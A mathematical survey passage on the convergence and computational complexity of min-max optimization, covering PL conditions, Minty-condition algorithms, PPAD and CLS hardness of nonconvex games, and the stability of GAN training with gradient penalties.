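Another way to weaken convexity-concavity is to keep a consequence of curvature and drop the curvature itself. A function $g$ satisfies a Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition if, for some constant $C$,

$$g(u) - \inf g \le C\|\nabla g(u)\|^2,$$

so a small gradient implies a near-optimal value. Gradient descent on a smooth function of this kind converges geometrically to a minimizer, even if the function is not convex. A game satisfies the two-sided condition if $f$ has the property in $x$ for every $y$, and $-f$ has it in $y$ for every $x$, with one constant for all. A critical point of such a game is always a saddle point, which removes the trouble with Forsaken.

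In February 2026, Mourrat proved in *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics* that the players can cycle even when the two-sided PL condition holds. The counterexample is a smooth function on $[-1, 1]^2$ with a single critical point, at the origin. Its descent-ascent flow is periodic from an open set of starting points.

For one variable on an interval, the PL condition reduces to a simple test: wherever the slope of a non-constant function is zero, its second derivative must be positive. So it is enough to arrange that $\partial_xf$ vanishes at one point on each horizontal line, with positive curvature there, and that $\partial_yf$ vanishes at one point on each vertical line, with negative curvature. Mourrat drew the level lines of $f$ first, so that these points form two straight lines through the origin, and then assigned values to the level lines.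 Near the origin the function is our curved game, $\tfrac\mu2x^2 + xy - \tfrac\mu2y^2$ with $\mu \approx 0.253$. Farther out, the level lines bend so that the flow conserves

$$H(x, y) = \tfrac14(x^2 + y^2)^2 + \tfrac13xy(x^2 - y^2).$$

The curves on which $H$ is constant are closed and surround the origin, like rounded squares, and the players go around them forever.

The theorem applies to the continuous flow. Finite descent-ascent steps do no better while the players remain in the outer region, because $H$ is convex, so a step along the tangent to one of its level curves lands on that curve or outside it.

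Strong convexity for one player does not eliminate periodic orbits, which remain in Mourrat's modification of the example, where $f$ is strongly convex in $x$ and satisfies the PL condition in $y$. The PL condition cannot replace monotonicity of $F$ because it constrains each player's problem separately, while monotonicity controls the interaction between the players' gradients.

Earlier convergence results still hold because they make extra assumptions. Near the saddle point, the two-sided condition makes $f$ curve upward in $x$ and downward in $y$, so the flow converges if it starts close enough. Proofs of global convergence let one player move much faster than the other. The fast player then always stays close to a best response, so the slow player in effect descends on $\Phi(x) = \max_y f(x, y)$. In Mourrat's counterexample, by contrast, both players move at the same speed.

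*Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (Ha, October 2026) shows how much longer the maximizer's step must be than the minimizer's when only the maximizer's problem satisfies a PL condition and the goal is a point where the gradient of $\Phi$ is small. Let $\kappa$ be the ratio of the gradient's Lipschitz constant to the PL constant (itself proportional to $1/C$). The maximizer's step must be longer by a factor of order $\kappa^2$, which is on the order of 10,000 for $\kappa = 100$. With a ratio of smaller order, the method can fail to find such a point even with exact gradients. Even with the best fixed ratio, the number of steps grows like $\kappa^2$, whereas a smoothed alternating method needs only order $\kappa$.

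### A polynomial-time algorithm under the Minty condition

Under the Minty condition, the bound on the number of iterations extragradient needs grows like $1/\epsilon^2$ in the accuracy $\epsilon$. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the dimension $d$ and $\log(1/\epsilon)$. The algorithm is a version of the ellipsoid method, not a gradient method, though it borrows extragradient's trial step. It keeps an ellipsoid guaranteed to contain the target points and repeatedly cuts it in half through the center.

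The solutions of the variational inequality can form a nonconvex set, as $\{-1, 0\}$ did for $x^3$, so halving a region may discard the wrong half. Minty solutions form a convex set, but there is no efficient way to check whether a given point is one. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore search for a Minty solution and stop as soon as the center $a$ approximately solves the usual variational inequality, a condition they can check with one linear minimization over $Z$.

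If the center $a$ lies in $Z$ and fails the check, the algorithm computes $\tilde a = P_Z\big(a - \tfrac{1}{2L}F(a)\big)$ and cuts perpendicular to $F(\tilde a)$. For every Minty solution $z^*$,

$$\langle F(\tilde a), a - z^*\rangle \ge \langle F(\tilde a), a - \tilde a\rangle \ge L\|a - \tilde a\|^2.$$

The first inequality is Minty's form at $\tilde a$. The second follows from the projection and the Lipschitz condition, as in Korpelevich's proof. Since $a$ is not an approximate solution, $\|a - \tilde a\|$ is at least a fixed multiple of $\epsilon$, so every Minty solution lies at least a fixed positive distance beyond the cut.

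The algorithm needs that margin because the set of Minty solutions may be a single point with no volume, and an ellipsoid could shrink around it without ever revealing an approximate solution. Cutting along $F(a)$, without the trial step, leaves no margin, and that version fails on an example in the paper. With the margin, some volume around every Minty solution survives all the cuts. Each cut reduces the ellipsoid's volume by a fixed fraction, so the algorithm must find an approximate solution before the ellipsoid becomes smaller than the surviving volume. For $xy$ on the square $[-1, 1]^2$, the paper's bound is about 370 iterations for $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 730 for $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$. A bound of order $1/\epsilon^2$ grows by a factor of $10^8$ over the same range.

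However, the iteration limit grows at least like $d^2$, where $d$ is the dimension. The ellipsoid is represented by a $d \times d$ matrix, which has $10^{12}$ entries for a neural network with a million weights.

Deciding whether a game satisfies the Minty condition is coNP-complete, so researchers expect no efficient test. The algorithm doesn't need one. If it runs out of volume, it can produce weights $\alpha_t$ on the points it has visited such that

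$$\sum_t\alpha_t\langle F(z_t), z_t - z\rangle < 0 \quad \text{for every } z \in Z.$$

This proves that no Minty solution exists, because a Minty solution $z$ would make every term non-negative. For the one-player game of minimizing $-x^2/2$ on $[-1, 1]$, equal weights on $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$ make the sum $-\tfrac14$ for every $z$. So in polynomial time we get either an approximate solution or a proof that the Minty condition fails, although finding a solution without the condition is PPAD-hard even when $F$ is linear.

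## Nonconvex quadratic games on a box: why no general guarantee is expected

Without the Minty condition, solving a variational inequality is PPAD-hard even for linear fields. But zero-sum games produce fields of a special kind, and an efficient method might still exist for those. The simplest place to look is a quadratic payoff on a box,

$$f(x, y) = x^\top Q_1x + x^\top Ay - y^\top Q_2y + b^\top x + c^\top y, \qquad x, y \in [0, 1]^d,$$

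where $Q_1$ has a negative eigenvalue, so $f$ is not convex in $x$. As the first section showed, the variational inequality still has a solution, because $F$ is continuous and the box is compact. Every solution is a first-order equilibrium, a point where neither player can gain to first order by moving alone. It may still be a poor choice for a player, as $x = 0$ was for $-x^2/2$.

On a box, the condition splits into one rule per coordinate. A coordinate of $x$ can lie strictly between 0 and 1 only if its partial derivative is zero. It can be at 0 only if the derivative is non-negative, and at 1 only if it is non-positive. For $y$ the signs are reversed.

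We can therefore find an exact equilibrium by brute force. We guess whether each coordinate is at 0, at 1 or in between, which turns the rules into linear equations and inequalities that a linear program can solve. Some guess must succeed. With three variables per player there are $3^6 = 729$ guesses, but with fifty there are about $5 \times 10^{47}$.

### PPAD and CLS

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a solution exists but doesn't give a fast way to find it. The complexity class PPAD contains search problems of this kind and is defined by a problem called End-of-the-Line. An instance might be a directed graph with $2^{100}$ nodes, each with at most one arrow in and at most one arrow out, described by a short program that computes any node's neighbours. Node 0 has an arrow out and none in, and the task is to find another node with exactly one arrow.

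Such a node must exist. The path from node 0 can never return to a node it has visited, because each node has at most one incoming arrow and node 0 has none. So the path must end. But it may pass through all $2^{100}$ nodes, and following it at a billion nodes per second would then take about $4 \times 10^{13}$ years. A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for End-of-the-Line, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to PPAD.

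In the class CLS, some quantity also improves at every step. An example is running gradient descent on a smooth nonconvex function over a box until the projected step is small. Every step lowers the function, which has a minimum, so the steps must become small. Ignoring constants, reaching accuracy $\epsilon$ takes $1/\epsilon^2$ steps, which is $10^4$ for $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $10^{40}$ for $\epsilon = 10^{-20}$. Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani proved that finding such a point is CLS-hard even for quadratic functions when $\epsilon$ shrinks like $2^{-d}$.

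CLS is contained in PPAD. Minimization becomes hard only when we want many digits of accuracy. A game has no single quantity that both players improve, and it becomes hard at much coarser accuracy.

### Hiding a variational inequality in a game

The standard construction starts with a field $F$ on $[0, 1]^d$ that need not come from any game, and sets

$$f(x, y) = \langle F(x), x - y\rangle.$$

Writing $J_F$ for the derivative matrix of $F$, the two gradients are

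$$\nabla_xf = F(x) + J_F(x)^\top(x - y), \qquad \nabla_yf = -F(x).$$

When $x = y$, the minimizer and the maximizer both push along $-F(x)$, the direction that solves the variational inequality for $F$.

The term $J_F(x)^\top(x - y)$ spoils this unless $x$ and $y$ are close. So suppose the rules require $|x_i - y_i| \le \Delta$ in every coordinate, and let $F(x) = Dx + c$. The payoff is then quadratic in $x$ and linear in $y$. If $s_i$ is the sum of the absolute values in column $i$ of $D$, the unwanted term is at most $\Delta s_i$ in coordinate $i$. At a first-order equilibrium there are three cases:

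1. If $F_i(x) < -\Delta s_i$, both players want to raise coordinate $i$. The player with the lower value can do so without breaking the rule, unless that value is already 1. So both values are 1.
2. If $F_i(x) > \Delta s_i$, the same argument with the directions reversed shows that both values are 0.
3. Otherwise $|F_i(x)| \le \Delta s_i$.

In every case $F_i(x)(z_i - x_i) \ge -\Delta s_i$ for all $z_i \in [0, 1]$, so $x$ solves the variational inequality for $F$ with error at most $\Delta s_i$ in coordinate $i$. An algorithm for these games would therefore solve every affine variational inequality on a box, and that problem is PPAD-hard even with a fixed error per coordinate.

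A one-dimensional example shows what the rule does. The variational inequality for $F(z) = \tfrac13 - z$ on $[0, 1]$ has the solutions 0, $\tfrac13$ and 1. Without the rule, the game $(\tfrac13 - x)(x - y)$ has first-order equilibria at $(0, 0)$, $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13)$ and $(1, 1)$, but also at $(\tfrac16, 0)$ and $(\tfrac23, 1)$, where $x$ does not solve the variational inequality. Requiring $|x - y| \le 0.1$ removes the last two but adds two line segments of equilibria near $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13)$: the points $(x, x + 0.1)$ with $x$ from $\tfrac13$ to about 0.433, and $(x, x - 0.1)$ with $x$ from about 0.233 to $\tfrac13$. On both segments $|F(x)|$ is at most 0.1, the permitted error.

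Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis introduced this approach in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2021), starting from a discrete problem and building a complicated smooth payoff. In *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024), Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues replaced that construction with the affine version above. They also showed that even a bilinear payoff is PPAD-hard if each player's constraint can depend differently on the other's choice. The payoff $\langle x, F(y)\rangle$ is enough for this hardness result if $y$ must equal $x$ but $y$ does not constrain $x$.

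These proofs depend on the shared constraint. When each player has a separate box and the payoff is concave in $y$, there are algorithms whose running time is polynomial in $d$ and $1/\epsilon$, even if the payoff is nonconvex in $x$.

### Separate constraints for each player

When two neural networks train against each other, each network's weights are constrained separately. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem remains hard in this setting, which had been an open question. Separate constraints do not force $x$ to stay near $y$, so their proof uses the equilibria where the two are far apart.

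The proof starts from Pure-Circuit, a PPAD-complete problem about a network of logic gates wired in loops. A solution gives every node the value 0, 1 or undefined so that all the gates are satisfied. Each node gets its own variables $x$ and $y$, which are far apart when the node's value is 1 and close together when it is 0. At each gate's output node, the proof multiplies a copy of the standard construction by the value that the gate should output.

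If that value is 0, the construction switches off and $x$ and $y$ end up close together, which is correct. If it is 1, either $x$ and $y$ are far apart, which is also correct, or they are close and $x$ solves the hidden variational inequality. So every equilibrium yields a solution to one of two PPAD-hard problems.

Each node also feeds later gates, which adds an unwanted multiple of $x - y$ to its gradients. Bernasconi and Castiglioni give every node many copies of its variables and add $M_i\|x_i - y_i\|^2$ to the payoff for copy $i$, with the weights $M_i$ spread over a grid. In some copies, the weight nearly cancels the unwanted term. In the others, one player moves toward the other, who moves away in the same direction, and they end up close together.

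This payoff is smooth but far from quadratic. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, first reduced it to a cubic polynomial and then replaced each cubic term with a quadratic one. To imitate $\theta^3$ for $\theta \in [0, 1]$, they add maximizing variables $z_1, \dots, z_m \in [0, 1]$ and the payoff

$$P(\theta, z) = \sum_{i=1}^m\frac{6i}{m^2}\Big(\theta - \frac im\Big)z_i.$$

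The maximizer sets $z_i = 1$ when $\theta > i/m$ and $z_i = 0$ when $\theta < i/m$. The derivative of $P$ in $\theta$ is then a step function that approximates $3\theta^2$. With $m = 10$ and $\theta = 0.55$, the first five variables are 1 and the derivative is 0.9, compared with $3\theta^2 = 0.9075$. Since an equilibrium depends only on derivatives, the quadratic can replace the cubic.

The problem remains hard even if no variable is squared and each variable appears in at most three terms. The payoff is then linear in each variable separately, and the nonconvexity comes entirely from products of one player's own variables, such as $x_1x_2$. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) independently proves PPAD-completeness for quadratic payoffs. It treats the nonconvexity as a failure of coordination within a team, and shows that the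 problem is already PPAD-complete with two players on each team.

### Which accuracy and which dimension

The results differ in which quantities can grow. "Inverse polynomial" means that $\epsilon$ shrinks like $1/d^k$ for some fixed power $k$, where $d$ is the number of variables per player.

| Source | Constraints | Payoff | Variables per player | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernasconi and colleagues, 2024 | shared | quadratic in $x$, linear in $y$ | growing | constant | PPAD-hard |
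| Bernasconi and Castiglioni | separate | smooth | growing | inverse polynomial | PPAD-hard |
| Bernasconi and colleagues, June 2026 | separate | quadratic | growing | inverse polynomial | PPAD-hard |
| Anagnostides and colleagues | separate | quadratic | growing | inverse polynomial | PPAD-complete |

Inverse polynomial accuracy is a modest requirement. In convex-concave games, extragradient is guaranteed to reach it in polynomially many steps, on the order of $1/\epsilon$ or $1/\epsilon^2$. For nonconvex quadratic games, no method can have a guarantee polynomial in $d$ and $1/\epsilon$ unless PPAD equals P, the class of problems with polynomial-time algorithms.

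For general smooth payoffs we can drop that condition. In *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) consider algorithms that learn about $f$ only by evaluating it and its gradient at chosen points. To reach inverse polynomial accuracy, every such algorithm needs a number of evaluations exponential in some power of $d$, even with unlimited computation between evaluations. This remains true if the algorithm can also evaluate second and higher derivatives, up to any fixed order.

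That bound cannot hold for quadratic payoffs. The gradient of a quadratic is affine, so $2d + 1$ gradient evaluations at suitable points determine the whole game, but the computation remains hard.

With one variable per player, a quadratic game can be solved with only nine guesses, but general smooth payoffs are harder. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) proves CLS-hardness on the unit square for piecewise polynomial payoffs. So unless CLS lies in P, no algorithm can solve these games in time polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy. The paper also proves that deterministic algorithms need on the order of $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ evaluations, which is about a thousand for $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, ignoring constants. A grid search reaches any fixed accuracy in two dimensions, so the problem is hard only at high precision.

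### A loop of equilibria

Some obstacles have nothing to do with computing time. Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, constructed a quadratic game in November with three variables per player. In our notation it is

$$f(x, y) = -\varphi(x) - \tfrac12\|x - y\|^2, \qquad \varphi(z) = z_1z_2 - z_1z_3 + z_2z_3 - z_2,$$

on $[0, 1]^3 \times [0, 1]^3$. The maximizer's gradient is $x - y$, so $y = x$ at every equilibrium. The minimizer then wants to climb $\varphi$, whose gradient is $(z_2 - z_3,\ z_1 + z_3 - 1,\ z_2 - z_1)$.

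On the edge of points $(t, 0, 0)$ this gradient is $(0, t - 1, -t)$. The first component is zero and the other two are at most zero, so a gradient step leaves the first coordinate unchanged and the box constraint keeps the other two at zero. Every point on the edge is therefore an equilibrium. The same check works for five more edges, and these six edges form a closed loop through six of the cube's eight corners. The only other equilibrium is $x = y = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, where the gradient is zero.

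Soleymani and colleagues ask whether a continuous update rule that leaves every equilibrium fixed can make the set of equilibria a stable global attractor. This means that play converges to the set from every starting point, and that players who start near the set stay near it. Because the box is compact, these two properties imply that after enough steps the rule maps the entire box into any given neighbourhood of the equilibria, however thin.

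An elementary argument shows that no such rule exists for this game. The box is connected, so its image under a continuous rule is also connected. But the image must contain both the loop and the isolated point, which lie in separate parts of a thin neighbourhood. The same argument covers every game with two or more isolated equilibria, including $-x^2/2$ on $[-1, 1]$.

Even if we give up on the isolated point, no continuous rule that rests at every point of the loop can make the loop alone a stable global attractor. This stronger conclusion follows from a general theorem that Soleymani and colleagues prove with cohomology, an algebraic way of detecting holes. To see why it holds here, suppose such a rule existed. The loop bounds a disc inside the box, like a soap film on a wire. After enough steps, the rule would carry the disc into a thin tube around the loop without moving the disc's rim.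 But a loop that runs once around such a tube does not bound any disc inside the tube, so no such rule exists.

The theorem covers projected descent-ascent and extragradient. It also covers optimistic and momentum methods when their stored gradients or momentum start from arbitrary values in a bounded region. The theorem implies that no continuous function can be zero exactly on the equilibria and decrease at every step elsewhere, which rules out proofs based on such a function. In convex-concave games, the distance to the solution set is such a function for extragradient, and the obstacle does not arise because that set is convex.

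An equilibrium is still easy to find. The point $x = y = (0, 0, 0)$ is one, and the payoff is concave in $y$, so the game belongs to the tractable class. If the maximizer always answers with $y = x$, the minimizer's gradient flow climbs $\varphi$ and reaches an equilibrium from every start. The flow goes to the center of the cube if it starts on the line joining the two corners that the loop misses, and to the loop otherwise. The only failure is that the center is unstable, because players who start near it but off that line move to the loop.

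The theorem does not cover methods that jump, use randomness, slide along the loop or aim for one chosen equilibrium. The exact loop is also fragile, since adding a small multiple of $z_1$ to $\varphi$ leaves no equilibria strictly inside the edge $(t, 0, 0)$. However, Soleymani and colleagues show that the obstacle remains for all quadratic games close enough to theirs, because the set of approximate equilibria still has a hole at suitable tolerances.

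### Worst cases and typical games

A hardness theorem rules out an algorithm that works quickly on every game in a class, but it doesn't show how common the hard games are. For example, in the game $(\tfrac13 - x)(x - y)$ on the square, which is concave in $x$, the plain descent-ascent flow takes almost every starting point to $(0, 0)$ or $(1, 1)$, both first-order equilibria.

The hard games are also unlike any that people would write down. Bernasconi and Castiglioni's proof uses at least $2^{64}$ copies of each node's variables, so each player has more than $10^{19}$ variables, and sets $\epsilon$ below $2^{-140}$, about $7 \times 10^{-43}$. They needed only polynomial growth, so they had no reason to optimize these constants. Hardness may well begin at much smaller sizes, but the theorem does not show where.

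With separate constraints, the hardness results leave the case of constant accuracy open. Bernasconi and colleagues note that, for smooth payoffs, these results do not rule out an algorithm that makes on the order of $d^{1/\epsilon}$ evaluations. For quadratic payoffs on simplices, known enumeration techniques run in quasi-polynomial time at fixed accuracy, meaning the exponent grows only like a power of $\log d$. Finding a point where neither player can gain more than 0.1 by deviating may therefore be much easier than achieving an error that shrinks with the dimension.

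Hardness for a class does not imply hardness for its subclasses. Convex-concave games, games satisfying the Minty condition and games concave in $y$ all include quadratic examples on a box, and all have efficient algorithms. A guarantee for neural networks would need a similar property that holds for their training games.

### The exponential time hypothesis

The PPAD and CLS results assume that these classes are not contained in P, which nobody has proved. In October 2026, AI systems disproved a related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables $n$. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$, with a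 computer-checked proof. OpenAI had announced its own disproof a day earlier.

The conclusions of this section hold even if the claimed refutation of ETH is correct. The PPAD-hardness result assumes only that End-of-the-Line has no polynomial-time algorithm, and a running time such as $2^{n/\log n}$ is still far from polynomial. The lower bounds on the number of evaluations need no assumption. The new algorithms also don't speed up anything in practice. According to Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

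A related result is more vulnerable to faster 3-SAT algorithms. Rubinstein showed in 2016 that finding equilibria of general two-player games takes quasi-polynomial time even at constant accuracy, assuming that End-of-the-Line takes exponential time. We can write an End-of-the-Line problem as a 3-SAT formula of proportional size, so a faster 3-SAT algorithm also speeds up End-of-the-Line. Rubinstein's assumption allows for logarithmic factors in the exponent, so whether it still holds depends on how much time the new algorithms save. Anagnostides and colleagues list as an open question whether Rubinstein's bound extends to team zero-sum games.

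## Generative adversarial networks: convex-concave in functions, nonconvex in weights

The hardness results of the previous section concern whole classes of games, so the games that people actually train may be easier. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are the best-studied case. Write $G_\theta(\zeta)$ for the image that a generator with weights $\theta$ makes from random noise $\zeta$. Write $D_\psi(x)$ for the score that a discriminator with weights $\psi$ gives to image $x$, with high scores for images that look generated. The original payoff is

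$$\mathbb{E}_\zeta\big[\ell(D_\psi(G_\theta(\zeta)))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ell(-D_\psi(x))\big], \qquad \ell(t) = -\ln(1 + e^{-t}),$$

where $x$ is a random real image. The generator minimizes the payoff and the discriminator maximizes it.

### The game in functions

Suppose that there are only $m$ possible images, that image $i$ makes up a share $q_i$ of the real data, and that the players need no networks. The generator picks a probability $p_i$ for each image, and the discriminator picks a score $D_i$. The payoff becomes

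$$f(p, D) = \sum_{i=1}^m\big[p_i\,\ell(D_i) + q_i\,\ell(-D_i)\big].$$

This is linear in $p$, which ranges over a simplex, and concave in $D$ because $\ell$ is concave, so the game is convex-concave. Its field has a Lipschitz constant of at most $3/2$, because $\ell$ has slope below 1 and a second derivative of size at most $1/4$. Extragradient with any constant step below $2/3$ therefore converges to an equilibrium, where $p = q$ and $D_i = 0$ for every image in the data. An image that never occurs in the data can have any score $D_i \ge 0$ at equilibrium.

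Nobody can run this method on real images because $m$ is too large. The number of possible $256 \times 256$ color images with 8 bits per channel has about 473,000 digits. Neural networks avoid storing a separate value for every image, but the players then adjust weights instead of probabilities and scores. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, point out that training with networks moves individual generated images past the discriminator's decision boundary instead of adjusting the density directly.

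### One weight per player

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the problem to one weight per player. All the real data sit at the point 0 on a line. The generator always outputs the point $\theta$, and the discriminator's score is $D(x) = \psi x$. Up to a constant, the payoff is

$$f(\theta, \psi) = \ell(\psi\theta).$$

The payoff is concave in $\psi$, as the maximizer needs, but it is also concave in $\theta$, where the minimizing generator needs convexity. With $\psi = 2$, the payoff is $-0.693$ at $\theta = 0$ and $-0.127$ at $\theta = 1$. A generator that outputs each of these points half the time has the average payoff, $-0.410$, while a generator with $\theta = \tfrac12$ has payoff $-0.313$. The payoff is linear when distributions are mixed, but not when weights are averaged.

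The origin is a saddle point, because the payoff is $\ell(0)$ whenever either weight is zero. The field is

$$F(\theta, \psi) = \ell'(\psi\theta)\,(\psi, -\theta),$$

which is the field of $xy$ times a positive factor, like the field of $e^{xy}$ in an earlier section. Its inner product with $(\theta, \psi)$ is zero everywhere, so the gradient flow circles the origin at a constant distance. A simultaneous descent-ascent step multiplies the squared distance by $1 + \eta^2\ell'(\psi\theta)^2$, which is about $1 + \eta^2/4$ near the origin. In Mescheder and colleagues' simulations, alternating steps went round in stable cycles. Their analysis near the origin gives the same picture when the discriminator takes several steps for each generator step, a common remedy in practice.

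The cycle occurs because the discriminator's slope $\psi$ is steepest when the generator reaches the data at $\theta = 0$, and it pushes the generator out the other side. Every slope gives the discriminator the same payoff at $\theta = 0$, so it has no gradient there to reduce the slope. In 2017 Nagarajan and Kolter had proved local convergence for data and generator distributions that have densities. Real images probably lie on a set of much lower dimension and so have no density, which would leave the discriminator's slope away from that set as unconstrained as it is in this example.

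Extragradient converges on this example, since the field is pseudo-monotone and Lipschitz on any bounded region. Near the origin, each step with $\eta = 1$ multiplies the squared distance to it by 0.8125. But most GAN training uses plain gradient steps or variants of Adam, so the usual fix is to change the game rather than the algorithm.

### Reading convergence from eigenvalues

When a game is not convex-concave, we can still ask what happens close to a critical point $z^*$. Let $A$ be the derivative matrix of $F$ at $z^*$. A gradient step multiplies a small error $z - z^*$ by approximately $I - \eta A$. An eigenvalue $a + ib$ of $A$ contributes the factor

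$$|1 - \eta(a + ib)|^2 = 1 - 2\eta a + \eta^2(a^2 + b^2),$$

which is below 1 exactly when $0 < \eta < 2a/(a^2 + b^2)$. If every eigenvalue has a positive real part, gradient steps that are small enough converge geometrically from every nearby start. Mescheder and colleagues work with $-F$, so the signs in their theorems are the other way round.

In the one-weight game,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

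with eigenvalues $\pm i/2$. The real parts are zero, so the linearized dynamics only rotate.

Azizian and colleagues bound the convergence rate in terms of the eigenvalues $\lambda$. If the step size $\eta$ is the smallest real part of $1/\lambda$, and $r$ is $\eta$ times the smallest real part of $\lambda$, then in the long run each step multiplies the squared error by at most $1 - r$. No other step size can bring this factor below $1 - 4r$.

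For a $2 \times 2$ matrix, both eigenvalues have positive real parts exactly when its trace and determinant are positive. *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (2026) applies this test to a high-dimensional model whose stability analysis splits into $2 \times 2$ blocks.

A locally stable point need not be an equilibrium, however. For $f(x, y) = -0.05x^2 + xy - \tfrac12y^2$, the derivative matrix of the field has trace 0.9 and determinant 0.9, so gradient steps converge to the origin. With a step size of 0.5, each step multiplies the squared distance to the origin by about 0.775 in the long run. Yet when $y = 0$, the minimizer's worst choice is $x = 0$. Stable points and equilibria coincide for monotone fields, but Azizian and colleagues note that in general neither property implies the other.

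### Gradient penalties

Because the trouble comes from a discriminator that stays steep at the data, we can charge it for being steep. The penalty

$$\frac\gamma2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_xD_\psi(x)\|^2$$

is subtracted from the discriminator's payoff. In the one-weight game it equals $\tfrac\gamma2\psi^2$, and the derivative matrix at the origin becomes

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & \gamma \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = \frac\gamma2 \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - \frac14}.$$

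For $\gamma > 0$ the trace is $\gamma$ and the determinant is $\tfrac14$, so both eigenvalues have positive real parts and gradient steps converge locally. The table gives the approximate number of steps needed near the origin to cut the squared distance by a factor of a million.

| $\gamma$ | Eigenvalues | Step size must be below | Best step size | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\pm0.5i$ | none works | – | never |
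| 0.1 | $0.05 \pm 0.50i$ | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1,375 |
| 0.5 | $0.25 \pm 0.43i$ | 2 | 1 | 48 |
| 1 | 0.5 (twice) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.05 and 4.95 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 338 |

At $\gamma = 1$ the rotation disappears. A heavier penalty slows training again, because the discriminator becomes too flat to guide the generator.

In this example the penalty also makes the flow converge from every starting point. The inner product of $F$ with $(\theta, \psi)$ is now $\gamma\psi^2$, which is never negative, so the origin solves the Minty variational inequality. The flow gets closer to the origin whenever $\psi \neq 0$, and it cannot stay on the line $\psi = 0$ unless $\theta = 0$ too.

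Adding Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to both real and generated data has the same effect on the eigenvalues as a penalty with $\gamma = \sigma^2/2$. The Wasserstein GAN replaces $\ell(t)$ with $t$ and limits the discriminator's slope. In the one-weight game, the best discriminator then jumps between slopes $-1$ and $1$ as $\theta$ changes sign, and Mescheder and colleagues proved that training with a fixed number of discriminator steps per generator step generally fails to converge. WGAN-GP, a popular variant, penalizes slopes that differ from 1. It also fails to converge, because a discriminator with slope 1 still moves the generator after it has matched the data.

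For real networks, Mescheder and colleagues proposed two penalties. R1 averages the squared gradient over real images, and R2 averages it over generated ones. They proved that with either penalty, simultaneous and alternating gradient steps converge geometrically if the players start close enough to equilibrium and the steps are small enough. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Some generator weights reproduce the data distribution exactly, and some discriminator weights give a score of zero on and around the data.
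- The function $\ell$ has non-zero slope and negative curvature at zero, as the logistic function does.
- The equilibrium weights form a smooth surface, since many weights give the same function, and the discriminator can detect any small change in the generator's distribution.

The core of the proof is short. At equilibrium the discriminator is flat around the data, so a small change to the generated images doesn't change their scores, and the generator's block of the derivative matrix is zero. In directions that change what the networks compute, the matrix is

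$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & B^\top \\ -B & Q \end{pmatrix},$$

where $Q$ is symmetric and positive definite because of the penalty, and $B$ sends no non-zero vector to zero because the discriminator detects every change. Let $(u, v)$ be an eigenvector of length 1. The $B$ terms cancel in the real part of its eigenvalue, which is $v^*Qv \ge 0$, where $v^*$ is the conjugate transpose. If $v$ were zero, the second row would give $Bu = 0$, hence $u = 0$, which is impossible. So every eigenvalue has a positive real part.

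### The theorems' assumptions, one at a time

The convex-concave theory assumes monotonicity, which already fails in a GAN with one weight per player. The penalty does not restore it, since the payoff is still concave in $\theta$. Measurements suggest that the rotation persists in larger GANs. *Limited-Memory LRSGA* (2025) estimates the eigenvalues during GAN training and interprets the dynamics as lightly damped rotation.

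$F$ also has no global Lipschitz constant. In the one-weight game, its derivative contains the entry $\psi^2\ell''(\psi\theta)$, which equals $-\psi^2/4$ at $\theta = 0$, so its magnitude grows without limit as $\psi$ grows. Deep networks have the same problem because they multiply weights across layers. In practice, people instead control how fast the discriminator's score changes as the image changes. This rate can also be unbounded, because standard softmax attention, the main component of Transformer networks, is not globally Lipschitz in its inputs.

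*ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) shows the consequence for one-step image generators. A plain Transformer discriminator collapsed during training. A version with bounded linear maps, normalized attention and scaled-down residual connections trained well, reaching a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 14.54, against 19.02 for a convolutional discriminator. FID compares feature statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

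The theorems also require closed convex sets. The space of all weights is closed and convex, but without constraints a solution may not exist. Constraining the discriminator's function can produce a nonconvex set of weights. For example, if $D(x) = abx$ and the slope $ab$ must lie between $-1$ and $1$, the weights $(a, b) = (10, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 10)$ are both allowed, but their midpoint $(5.05, 5.05)$ gives a slope of about 25.5.

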